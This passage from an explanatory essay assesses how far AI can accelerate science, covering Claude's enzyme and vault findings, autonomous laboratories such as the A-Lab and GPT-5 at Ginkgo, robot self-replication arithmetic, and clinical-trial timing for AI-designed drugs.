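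Another example is testing whether drugs are safe for the heart. Some drugs disturb the heart's rhythm by blocking the channels through which charged particles enter and leave its cells. In 2017 Elisa Passini and colleagues at the University of Oxford simulated the effects of 62 drugs on 1,213 virtual human heart cells, each slightly different. The simulations predicted with 89 percent accuracy which drugs carried a known risk of a dangerous rhythm, and the researchers concluded that this was better than animal tests. The simulations still relied on laboratory measurements of how strongly each drug blocked each channel, so they replaced the use of animals but not all the laboratory work.

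A simulation this accurate is more useful for screening than for a final decision. Suppose it classifies 90 percent of dangerous compounds and 90 percent of safe ones correctly, and a company has 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are dangerous. It will flag 90 of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 90 of the safe ones. The company can set those aside and continue with the other 820, only 10 of which are dangerous. That's a large saving, but nobody would give the 820 to patients without further tests.

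The most demanding example comes from physics. When the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, its laboratories began relying on supercomputers to judge whether the ageing weapons would still work. They could do this because they knew the physics well, had records of more than 1,000 earlier tests, and kept running experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Toxicologists know much less about how an unfamiliar compound might damage a liver, and they cannot write equations for damage whose mechanism they have not discovered.

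### The enzyme system Anthropic announced

Old data can also contain things that nobody has thought to look for. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (September 2026) presents such a search as the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. The researchers asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

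One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, which was also first noticed as a set of unexplained repeats. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why earlier searches might have missed it. Ordinary search programs sort sequences by features chosen in advance, so they overlook other oddities. Human experts notice such oddities but cannot look through 1.9 billion protein clusters.

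The laboratory then found that the virus produces the repeats as separate pieces of RNA during an infection, which suggests that they have a function. Nobody yet knows what it is, or whether the system could edit genes. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper had already described the enzyme in one virus, along with the stretch of DNA next to it. Anthropic's contribution was to recognise the repeats, connect them with a neighbouring gene and propose that the enzyme, repeats and gene form a family of systems.

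Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had just completed his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. He also said his team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre told CNN he could not show that Anthropic had deliberately taken the work. He thought information about it might have reached the model through training, but found it more plausible that the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

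The dispute matters for judging Claude because, if it had learned about the repeats from Mestre's drafts, the search tested its memory more than its ability to notice something new. Yoon and colleagues report that, in the transcripts, Claude found the repeats by examining the DNA directly, and they trace this to internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is evidence about how Claude recognised the pattern, but training could still have made it more inclined to find this one interesting. Outsiders would need to know what was in the training data to check this.

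Whether an AI found the pattern in 21 hours or a research group had found it first matters less for the question of whether existing data hold undiscovered biology, because the sequences were already in a database either way. Neither account includes an explanation of what the system does. Gustavo Sudre, a professor of genomic neuroimaging and AI at King's College London, told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

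A later biological result from Anthropic, reported in November, illustrates that work. Vaults are hollow protein shells found by the thousands in plant and animal cells, and nobody knows their purpose. A report on the Russian site iXBT, *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), describes how Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins and found possible vault proteins in 29 large groups of bacteria, four groups of archaea (another kind of single-celled organism) and viruses that infect bacteria. Claude then helped choose 44 genes for laboratory tests in the bacterium *E. coli*. The researchers could purify proteins from 15 of them, and seven of those proteins formed vault-like particles.

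The laboratory confirmed 16 percent of the chosen genes, or 47 percent of those whose proteins it could purify. Some of the others may form vaults in their own species, since *E. coli* often handles foreign proteins badly. Nobody could have picked the seven confirmed genes from the list of 44 by reading it. But the search still saved work, because testing 44 genes takes far less effort than testing every candidate in a database of 15 billion proteins.

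Outside biologists gave much of the credit to the experiments. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that the search result did not surprise Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas, because earlier research had pointed to such proteins. He considered the proof that the particles form to be the real advance. The result is a preprint that independent experts have not yet reviewed. Mestre says that he had also been working on bacterial and viral vaults with Claude's help, and finds the coincidence suspicious. Anthropic denies that his work influenced its analyses.

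### One drug, different kinds of question

Existing data can usually answer only some of a project's questions. Suppose again that an AI proposes a new compound for dry macular degeneration. It can probably get the shape of the target protein from AlphaFold, and it can search published records for similar compounds that have damaged the liver. Existing data settle questions like these when many people have already measured the same thing, or when the rival answers predict clearly different values for something on record, as with Mercury.

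A simulation could predict whether a compound would disturb the heart's rhythm. A laboratory would first measure how strongly the compound blocks the heart's ion channels, which takes days, and the simulation could then replace a longer animal study. This is possible because researchers know the mechanism and have checked the method against drugs whose effects on patients they already knew. The simulation would still miss any harm to the heart that worked in a way its equations left out.

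Finding out whether the compound slows the loss of sight requires a new measurement, because nobody with the disease has taken it. Records from earlier trials could help an AI estimate the chances of success and pick better candidates, but researchers would still have to make and test each compound.

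## Whether AI can build and run its own laboratories

AI can now design a compound much faster than chemists can make it. Coley (2026), an MIT chemical engineer who has worked on both the software and the robots, calls this the "execution gap" in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*. Coley writes that some molecules take months or years to make, and that the ones AI ranks highest often do worse than expected in tests. Materials scientists have the same problem. According to *From prediction to realization*, AI has identified millions of inorganic crystals that should be stable, but laboratories had made only several hundred of them when the predictions appeared.

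AI that ran laboratories would narrow this gap. AI that also built them would make the physical steps cheaper, and in Jones's model the cost of those steps limits how much AI can speed up research. There is much more evidence about running laboratories than about building them.

### One cycle, step by step

An autonomous laboratory repeats a cycle of choosing an experiment, preparing it, running it, measuring the result and using the result to choose again. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California makes inorganic powders this way. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe its cycle:

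1. **Choose.** People give the system a target compound. Software that has learned from published recipes proposes up to five ways to make it, based on how chemists made similar compounds, and a second program picks the temperature.
2. **Prepare.** A machine weighs and mixes the starting powders and puts them in a crucible.
3. **Run.** A robotic arm loads the crucible into one of four furnaces, which heats it for four hours.
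4. **Measure.** Another arm takes the cooled sample to be ground up and X-rayed. Crystals scatter X-rays in a pattern that depends on how their atoms are arranged, and software works out from the pattern which compounds are present.
5. **Update.** If the target makes up half the product or less, a planning program chooses different starting powders and tries again.

The planning program can replace some experiments with reasoning. It is based on the assumption that powders usually react two at a time, and it records every such reaction observed. When a new recipe would lead to a mixture that has already come up, the program can predict what happens next and skip the test. In some searches this removed up to 80 percent of the possible recipes.

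People still choose the targets, supply the powders and deal with breakdowns. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the robots often can't recover, so a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed, as Scientific American reports in *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so the robots could start it.

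Small failure rates add up quickly in a long procedure. Suppose a cycle takes 200 movements and each succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. About 82 percent of cycles would then run without trouble, and a laboratory that completes 21 cycles a day would need help about four times a day. At a success rate of 99.99 percent per movement, it would need help once every two or three days.

### The dispute over the A-Lab's results

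In November 2023 the A-Lab's developers reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected publicly to the analysis. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, examined the 41 compounds and two more that the team had made with human help, and concluded that none was new.

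Leeman and colleagues thought that two thirds of the A-Lab's claimed successes were probably known materials in which two metals occupy the same kind of position in the crystal at random. Many known materials are like this, but the calculations behind the A-Lab's targets gave each metal its own position, which would make a different compound. The two versions can have almost identical X-ray patterns, and Leeman and colleagues also found that the software had often fitted the patterns badly. According to Chemistry World (2024), Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied that a person could certainly do a better analysis, but that the aim had been to find out what an autonomous laboratory could do.

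The A-Lab's developers, Szymanski and colleagues, explained in an *Author Correction* published in Nature in January 2026 that by "new" they had meant new to the lab's software, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. After checking the other 40 by hand, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, so the success rate is now 36 out of 57, or 63 percent.

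The critics were right about novelty, the more exciting claim. The developers' claim to have made their target materials mostly stands, though they count a partly random version of a target as a success, and many samples contained large amounts of by-products. The argument over the 17 days of experiments lasted more than two years. Software that could read X-ray patterns as well as Palgrave might have prevented it, whereas more furnaces would not have shortened it.

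The A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day. It also saves time between a result and the next attempt because it can work overnight. Scientific American puts its present pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher. But automation does not shorten a four-hour heating step, and the laboratory's fixed heating time limited what it could make. Eleven of the 17 targets it failed to make involved slow reactions. When people reground the failed samples and heated them again at higher temperatures, they made two more of the targets.

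### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

The A-Lab's software can do only one kind of chemistry. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues instead connected a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, to a laboratory in Boston where the company Ginkgo Bioworks runs experiments by remote control. The task was to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and extract from broken-up bacteria rather than in living cells.

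GPT-5 designed experiments to test recipes for making a fluorescent protein. Each plastic plate had 384 small wells and tested 78 recipes four times each. A program rejected designs that the equipment could not carry out. Robots filled the wells, kept the plates warm and measured how brightly the protein glowed, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. In six months the project tested 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27 percent more protein per litre.

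GPT-5 deserves only part of the credit for the lower cost. Extract and DNA made up over 90 percent of the cost of the earlier recipe, and Ginkgo's procedure used a smaller, fixed amount of each in every well. If the new recipe had used the earlier amounts and its yield had stayed the same, it would have cost about $530 a gram, 24 percent less than the earlier recipe. Ginkgo's staff also improved the extract and the DNA shortly before GPT-5 got internet access and a paper describing the earlier recipe. This makes it hard to tell which change produced the gains, as The Decoder points out in *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*.

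People also did more of the bench work than the word "autonomous" suggests. At first, results from supposedly identical wells varied by more than 40 percent. Staff had to reformulate several solutions so the robots could dispense them accurately, which brought the typical variation down to 17 percent. They also wrote the robots' instructions, ordered ingredients that GPT-5 had specified, and loaded and unloaded the machines. The $422 figure comes from tests that people ran by hand in small tubes, because the reaction gets more oxygen there than in the plates. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the work needed experienced operators and covered only one protein. When the team tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins, it produced enough of six for a standard test to detect.

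GPT-5 made serious design errors in only two of the 480 plates in the main experiment. In one, a unit conversion mistake left every well with nothing but two sugars.

The timing gives some support to the fast view. A plate usually needed about 20 hours to react, so six successive rounds would have taken five days if every plate in a round had run at once. They took six months. Most of the delay came from work, equipment shortages and repairs to the method rather than from biology, and better AI and more machines could reduce it. The last three rounds took only two months. This was largely a gain in throughput, but a better-run laboratory could also have had its answer much sooner because so much of the delay between rounds was avoidable.

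### When people do the bench work

FutureHouse's AI system Robin had no robots to run experiments. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes how it looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration. Robin searched the literature and proposed that helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris better might treat the disease. It suggested candidate drugs, and people tested ten of them on cells in a dish. One worked, so Robin proposed measuring which genes it affected and then suggested a second set of drugs. The best of those was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma.

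The team went from the idea for Robin to a finished paper in two and a half months. Robin read and planned quickly, but that did not shorten the tests on the cells. Choosing existing drugs did save time, because nobody had to make a new molecule.

According to the reader's comment under Blekhman's essay, the people in the laboratory also replaced both the cells Robin had asked for and the debris, using plastic-like beads instead of fragments of light-sensing cells. The paper published in Nature in May 2026 includes a check in primary human cells, so the easier materials mainly affected which drugs reached that check. The same reader raises a problem that will grow as AI produces more ideas. If laboratories can test only a shrinking fraction of them, more depends on how the AI ranks them, and nobody learns whether the rejected ones would have worked. The reader suggests always testing two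 or three low-ranked candidates alongside the favourites, which would cost little.

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, which appeared in the same issue, also left the experiments to people. It proposed drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, and some showed promise in cancer cells in a dish. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that both teams say the treatments still need preclinical and clinical testing, and that they designed the systems to work with scientists. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, FutureHouse said that ripasudil was not yet a "move-37" moment, referring to a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised expert players.

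At Capable, the start-up with the 24-hour laboratory, people also do the work with animals. A company advertisement, jobless.dev's *Founding Scientist (In-Vivo)*, describes an ideal day in which a model proposes a molecule overnight, chemists make it by lunchtime, and a scientist injects it into the tail veins of mice in the afternoon. The first results arrive two hours later, and by evening the scientist has dosed 300 mice. Another advertisement, from Capable Labs, asks for people who can collect blood and organs and are willing to perform surgery. Both are recruitment material, and no outside group seems to have checked the company's claim that it ran more than 138 placebo-controlled mouse trials in six months.

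If the description is accurate, Capable has cut latency as well as raising throughput. It says most biotechnology companies need weeks to get from a finished molecule to animal data. Its in-house facilities and advance approvals help it avoid queues and deliveries. Its choice of subject also helps, because the first programme aims to reduce how much sleep people need, and a scientist can see on the same day whether a mouse is sleeping less. A company working on dementia could build the same laboratory but would have to wait longer than two hours for its results.

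| Step | A-Lab | GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Robin | Capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | People pick targets, software picks recipes | GPT-5, from ingredients people stock | Robin | Model and scientists |
| Prepare | Robots, with powders people supply | People make extract and solutions, robots mix them | People | Chemists |
| Run | Robots | Robots | People | People dose the mice |
| Measure | Robots, later rechecked by people | Robots, with final tests by hand | People measure, Robin analyses | People and sensors |
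| Update | Software | GPT-5 | Robin | Model and scientists |

### Giving advice to beginners

Amodei's virtual biologist could direct people until robots were good enough to replace them. AI could help expand this workforce quickly by coaching beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how much AI helps people with little laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 153 people to use either AI models from mid-2025 or only ordinary internet searches for a series of tasks in a real biology laboratory.

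In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a more than twofold advantage.

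These models could answer difficult written questions about biology, so a lack of information probably wasn't what held most of the beginners back. Someone can know exactly how to move cells to a fresh dish and still contaminate them. The trial is weaker evidence of what AI could do with trained technicians, who already have the manual skills and mainly need to know which experiment to run next. Newer models might also be better at teaching, but nobody has published a similar trial with models from 2026. Training looks more promising in Capable's advertisement, where a recruit learns tail-vein injections within a month, though presumably with an experienced colleague nearby.

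### What robots can handle, and what they cost

Coley describes today's best autonomous laboratories as "fenced-in explorers", which move quickly inside an area people have marked out. The limits are often physical. Powders stick, thick liquids are hard to measure out, and some chemicals spoil on contact with air. The A-Lab avoids the last problem by attempting only compounds that should be stable in air. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, told Scientific American that automation in his laboratory was roughly where Waymo's self-driving cars had been five years earlier. At that earlier point, Waymo ran a driverless taxi service in part of the Phoenix area.

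Automated laboratories can work on an enormous scale. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, using plates with 1,536 wells and microscopes that photograph the cells. Roche said in March 2026 that AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25 percent faster than usual. The two figures come from different companies, but they suggest that a huge increase in throughput may reduce the total time only modestly. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a start-up that combines scientific AI with its own laboratories, thinks most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize depend on intelligence rather than on the number of experiments. In his view, brute force produces a slightly better drug. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is consistent with Amodei's reading of the history of biology.

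Automated laboratories vary greatly in price. The United States Department of Energy opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at one of its laboratories in December 2025. The Innovative Genomics Institute in California has a $1 million system that studies microbes from the guts of cattle and needs only one engineer and one microbiologist. Smith and colleagues report that ingredients and disposable plastic account for most of the running costs of such laboratories. Replacing the last technicians would therefore leave most of those costs in place, although it would let the laboratory run through the night.

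Humanoid robots might eventually work in ordinary laboratories without any redesign. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree announced a small one for about $6,000, less than many laboratory instruments cost. But holding a struggling mouse and finding its vein requires far better hands and a far better sense of touch than walking or dancing does. AI companies still need people. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) describes how Anthropic is recruiting scientists for its own laboratories.

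### How better instruments sped up the Human Genome Project

A cleverer researcher can also replace an instrument instead of operating it faster. This happened to DNA sequencing during the Human Genome Project, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite. For most of the 1990s, technicians poured thin slabs of gel between glass plates and loaded DNA samples onto them by hand. In the late 1990s, manufacturers replaced the slabs with bundles of very thin tubes that machines could refill and load automatically. By June 2000, the project's centres were reading more than 1,000 letters of DNA a second around the clock, enough to cover the genome once in under six weeks.

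Later instruments brought a much larger improvement. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and less than $1,500 by late 2015, so the cost halved about every eleven months on average. Most of the fall came after 2007, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel. A 1995 estimate of the possible speedup that considered only better management of gel sequencing would have been too low by a factor of thousands.

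Sequencing suited this approach because machines can read each fragment of DNA separately, so engineers could make the reactions smaller and run more of them side by side. Even so, the founders of Solexa, whose method now dominates the field, began work on it in the late 1990s, and the company did not sell its first sequencer until 2006. AI might shorten this kind of development considerably by designing better prototypes, but engineers would still have to build each one and find out why it failed.

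### Robots that build robots

One laboratory full of new instruments would do little for science as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to direct human workers at first, while industry develops robots that can do physical work. Once robots could also make more robots, and the factories for them, the number of workers would no longer depend on the number of people. Each generation of robots would help build a larger one, so production would grow exponentially. A stock of robots that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2^(10/*d*) in a decade:

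| Time to double | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|
| 8 years | 2.4-fold |
| 4 years | 5.7-fold |
| 2 years | 32-fold |
| 1 year | about 1,000-fold |

The first row is close to the current rate. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9 percent more than the year before, and at that rate the number doubles every eight years. Most of these robots do jobs like welding and moving parts. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. People still do much of the work of building robots, so these figures don't measure how fast a self-expanding industry would grow.

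A simple calculation shows what it would depend on. Suppose it takes 4,000 hours of robot labour to make one robot, including its parts and its share of the factory, and each robot works 8,000 hours a year. If new robots were ready immediately, the stock would double about every four months. Now suppose two years pass between the labour and the finished robot, because factories and mines take time to build. If *g* is the annual growth rate and *D* is the delay in years:

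*g* × e^(*g* × *D*) = robots that one robot can make in a year

If each robot builds two robots a year and the delay is two years, *g* is about 0.6 and the stock doubles about every 14 months. If robots became ten times as productive, the stock would still take about six months to double. The delay matters more as robots become more productive, just as waiting matters more in Amdahl's law as thinking gets faster.

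Growth on this scale would still transform laboratory science. If the number of robots doubled every 14 months, there would be about 380 times as many after ten years, and laboratories could afford far more equipment. The calculation assumes that robots can already do every job in the chain, from mining copper to repairing each other. Until they can, people will have to do the remaining jobs, and their pace will limit how fast production can grow.

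### How long construction takes

The delay depends on what someone is building and how. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC opened a factory in Japan less than two years after construction began in 2022. Its first factory in Arizona, begun in 2021, did not reach full production until late 2024. Differences in labour and permits explain some of the gap. In early 2020, builders in Wuhan used prefabricated rooms and thousands of workers to put up a 1,000-bed hospital in about ten days. An ordinary biology laboratory is more like that hospital than a chip factory, so AI with enough robots and ready-made modules might well build one in weeks.

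The largest scientific instruments are harder to build quickly. The underground neutrino detector in southern China took more than ten years to build. At its centre is an acrylic sphere 35 metres across, holding 20,000 tonnes of liquid. Filling the sphere took about six months, because the team purified the liquid as it went in and had to balance the pressure on the two sides of the acrylic. A larger purification plant might have saved a few months. Digging the cavern and assembling the sphere were mostly labour, and tireless robots might have done both much faster.

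CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and sent the first protons around it in September 2008. Nine days later a faulty connection between two magnets failed and damaged part of the machine, which did not run again for 14 months. A better inspector, whether a person or an AI, might have found the fault beforehand. But nobody could start the repairs until the magnets, which operate at −271°C, had warmed up, and cooling a section of the ring again takes several weeks.

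## Whether biological waiting times and clinical trials can be shortened

Biological experiments often involve long waits. Amodei accepts that cells and animals "run at a fixed speed", but researchers have shortened several of these waits, mostly by using a different organism or leaving out a step.

| Process | Usual duration | How researchers have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| The bacterium *E. coli* divides | 20 minutes | Use *Vibrio natriegens*, which divides in about 10 |
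| Human cells in a dish double in number | About a day | Start with more cells |
| Wheat grows from seed to seed | 4 to 6 months | Light the plants for 22 hours a day, which cuts this to about 2 months |
| Geneticists make a mouse with a chosen mutation | 1 to 2 years | Edit the fertilised egg with CRISPR, which takes a few months |
| A mouse grows old | 18 to 24 months | Use the turquoise killifish, which ages within about 6 months |
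| A treatment changes how long people live | Years to decades | Measure something that changes sooner |

Wheat is unusual because researchers can make the plants themselves develop faster. They can do little to speed up development in mammals. Warmth speeds up chemical reactions, but human cells start to die a few degrees above body temperature. CRISPR saved time by removing a round of breeding. Geneticists used to alter stem cells, put them into an embryo and breed the resulting animals until some carried the mutation in every cell. With CRISPR, they can edit the fertilised egg, so the first mice born may already carry the mutation.

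Researchers can get results sooner by studying shorter-lived animals. A laboratory can follow several generations of killifish from birth to death while one mouse grows old, but a drug that lengthens a fish's life may do nothing for a mouse or a person. Human outcomes take the longest to observe and are the hardest to find substitutes for, so disagreements about biological waiting are mostly about clinical trials.

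### Amodei and Teslo on why trials are slow

Amodei thinks much, though not all, of the slowness of clinical trials comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it does more good than harm. He expects AI to design much better drugs, which would go through trials much faster. Finishing trials in about a year would be fast enough for his forecast.

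Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that he has confused the probability that a drug works and is safe with the time it takes to run the trial. That probability is only about 10 percent for drugs entering trials today. Better drug design could raise it, but hospitals would still have to recruit patients, and the patients' bodies would still need time to respond. Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make trials cheaper and faster, thinks that confidence in a drug has little effect on how long either step takes.

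She was responding to an interview in which, by her account, Amodei speculated that trials would take one year. In the transcript published by the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, Patel supposes that they take a year, and Amodei says only that they will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". The error matters little because Amodei's 2024 essay gives about the same figure.

A more important difference is that Amodei's essay is about how much a drug helps, whereas Teslo writes about how likely it is to help. A drug can be almost certain to work and still help only slightly. Teslo is right that a high probability of success does not by itself shorten a trial, but the size of the benefit affects the trial's length by an amount statisticians can calculate.

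### What a stronger drug changes

Many trials compare averages, such as the average blood pressure of patients who took a drug and patients who took a placebo. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

patients per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d*, the standardised effect, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent limit on false positives. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

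A more effective drug can make a clinical trial much shorter because the trial needs fewer patients, but each patient must still be treated for just as long. A trial of a weak drug with a standardised effect of 0.2 needs 392 patients in each of two groups, while a trial of a strong drug with an effect of 0.8 needs 25 in each. If hospitals can recruit 20 patients a month and doctors measure the result after a year of treatment, the weak drug's trial takes 39 months to fill and 51 months in total. The strong drug's trial fills in two and a half months and finishes after fourteen and a half, of which twelve are the treatment year that no improvement in the drug's effect would remove.

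Other trials count events, such as heart attacks or deaths, and end when enough have happened. With equal groups, the number of events needed for 80 percent power is about:

events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *h*)² ≈ 31.4 / (ln *h*)²

Here *h* is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the other group. The last column of the table assumes that 2,000 patients all start on the same day and that 5 percent of those without the drug have an event each year.

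| Reduction in risk | Events needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 247 | About 3 years |
| 50 percent | 66 | About 11 months |
| 70 percent | 22 | About 4 months |

These figures support Amodei. For trials that count events, a much better drug saves years of waiting as well as patients.

The calculation assumes that the drug works from the first day. A drug that prevents heart attacks by slowing the build-up of fat in the arteries might not reduce them for a year, in which case a four-month trial would find no benefit. A group of 25 patients is also far too small to reveal uncommon side effects. For drugs that people with non-life-threatening conditions will take for years, international guidelines recommend testing the drug on about 1,500 people, at least 100 of them for a year, however well it works.

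Some harms take far longer than a year to appear. In 1971 doctors linked a rare cancer in young women to diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone their mothers had taken during pregnancy. An AI that understood the biology might have predicted the cancer, but no trial of ordinary length could have found it.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

Amodei's main example of fast clinical testing is the messenger RNA vaccines for COVID-19. Moderna and American government scientists settled on their vaccine's design by 13 January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome. The first volunteer received it on 16 March. Pfizer and BioNTech began a large trial of their own vaccine in late July. By mid-November they had counted 170 cases of COVID-19 among more than 43,000 participants, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised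 that vaccine for emergency use on 11 December and gave it full approval in August 2021.

COVID-19 vaccine developers saved time mostly through earlier research and by overlapping stages of work. Years of research on related coronaviruses had already taught scientists which viral protein to use and how to keep it in the right shape. Companies began later phases before they had finished earlier ones, and governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. But participants in the Pfizer trial still waited three weeks between doses, and its main analysis counted only cases that began at least a week after the second dose, to give the immune system time to respond. The FDA also wanted at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half the participants.

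The trials could finish quickly because the virus was spreading quickly. If infections had been ten times rarer, researchers would have needed ten times as long, or ten times as many people, to count 170 cases. When infections fell sharply in Britain in the spring of 2020, the Oxford team worried that its trial might not produce a result and added trials in Brazil and South Africa. A few years earlier, researchers testing a Zika vaccine enrolled more than 2,000 people, but the epidemic faded and too few became infected to show whether the vaccine worked, a problem that a better vaccine would not have solved.

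Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the COVID vaccines in about two months. Even if the large trial had begun at once, there would barely have been time to give two doses, wait for immunity and count infections. Regulators would probably have had to rely on deliberately infecting volunteers or on measuring antibody levels, and nobody had yet tested whether those levels predicted protection against COVID.

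In 2021, after millions of people had received mRNA Covid vaccines, doctors found that the vaccines occasionally inflamed the heart muscle, mostly in young men. The inflammation usually appeared within days, so researchers would have needed a much larger trial to detect it, and a longer trial of the same size would hardly have helped.

### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

No drug discovered by AI had full FDA approval as of November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest was zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, with a decision due in early 2027. *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reports that zasocitinib beat a similar pill already on the market. People dispute whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because the company that discovered it used physics-based simulation as well as machine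 learning. Psoriasis suits fast trials because patients' skin often clears within a few months, and researchers usually measure the main result after about 16 weeks.

Rentosertib has a better claim to the label, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* gives the results of an earlier trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while the placebo group could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 people.

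In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had begun treatment in a Phase III trial, in which each patient will receive the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III, if things go well. According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), the trial will involve 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and run until the end of 2029.

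That is about 40 months, though each patient is treated for only 12. Much of the rest presumably goes on finding patients with an uncommon disease and analysing the results, so using more hospitals in more countries could probably shorten it. If the two groups are equal, the trial has 80 percent power to detect a standardised effect of about 0.31. Insilico therefore seems to have planned for a drug whose effect is useful but too small to test reliably with 25 patients per group.

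Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate in trials, mainly because too few have finished the later phases. A small 2024 analysis found that 80 to 90 percent of them passed Phase I but only about 40 percent passed Phase II, a rate similar to that of ordinary drugs. This is what one would expect if AI had become good at designing safe molecules but not at choosing which biological process to target. The tracker cites an FDA figure of about 70 percent for all drugs passing Phase I. Raising that to 85 percent, with everything else unchanged, would yield about a fifth more drugs.

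The Nobel laureate chemist Michael Levitt told the same conference that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. Teslo thinks that AI will need far more data from people to make near-certain predictions, and that small early trials are the best source. If so, AI predictions would improve only as fast as those trials produce results.

### Why few companies develop drugs for osteoporosis

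Teslo's main evidence comes from osteoporosis, which weakens the bones and mostly affects women after menopause. When researchers remove a rat's ovaries, the rat loses bone much as women do after menopause, and its response to a drug predicts theirs unusually well. Teslo reports that 83.7 percent of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 57.8 percent across all diseases.

Trials that test whether a drug prevents fractures typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two candidate drugs remain in late-stage development. The trials are large and long because fractures are rare. Suppose 12,000 women take part, half of them receive the drug, and 0.7 percent of those without it break a hip each year. If the drug cuts the risk by 30 percent, the two groups together will have about 71 hip fractures a year,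 and researchers will need about three and a half years to count the 247 required to detect that reduction.

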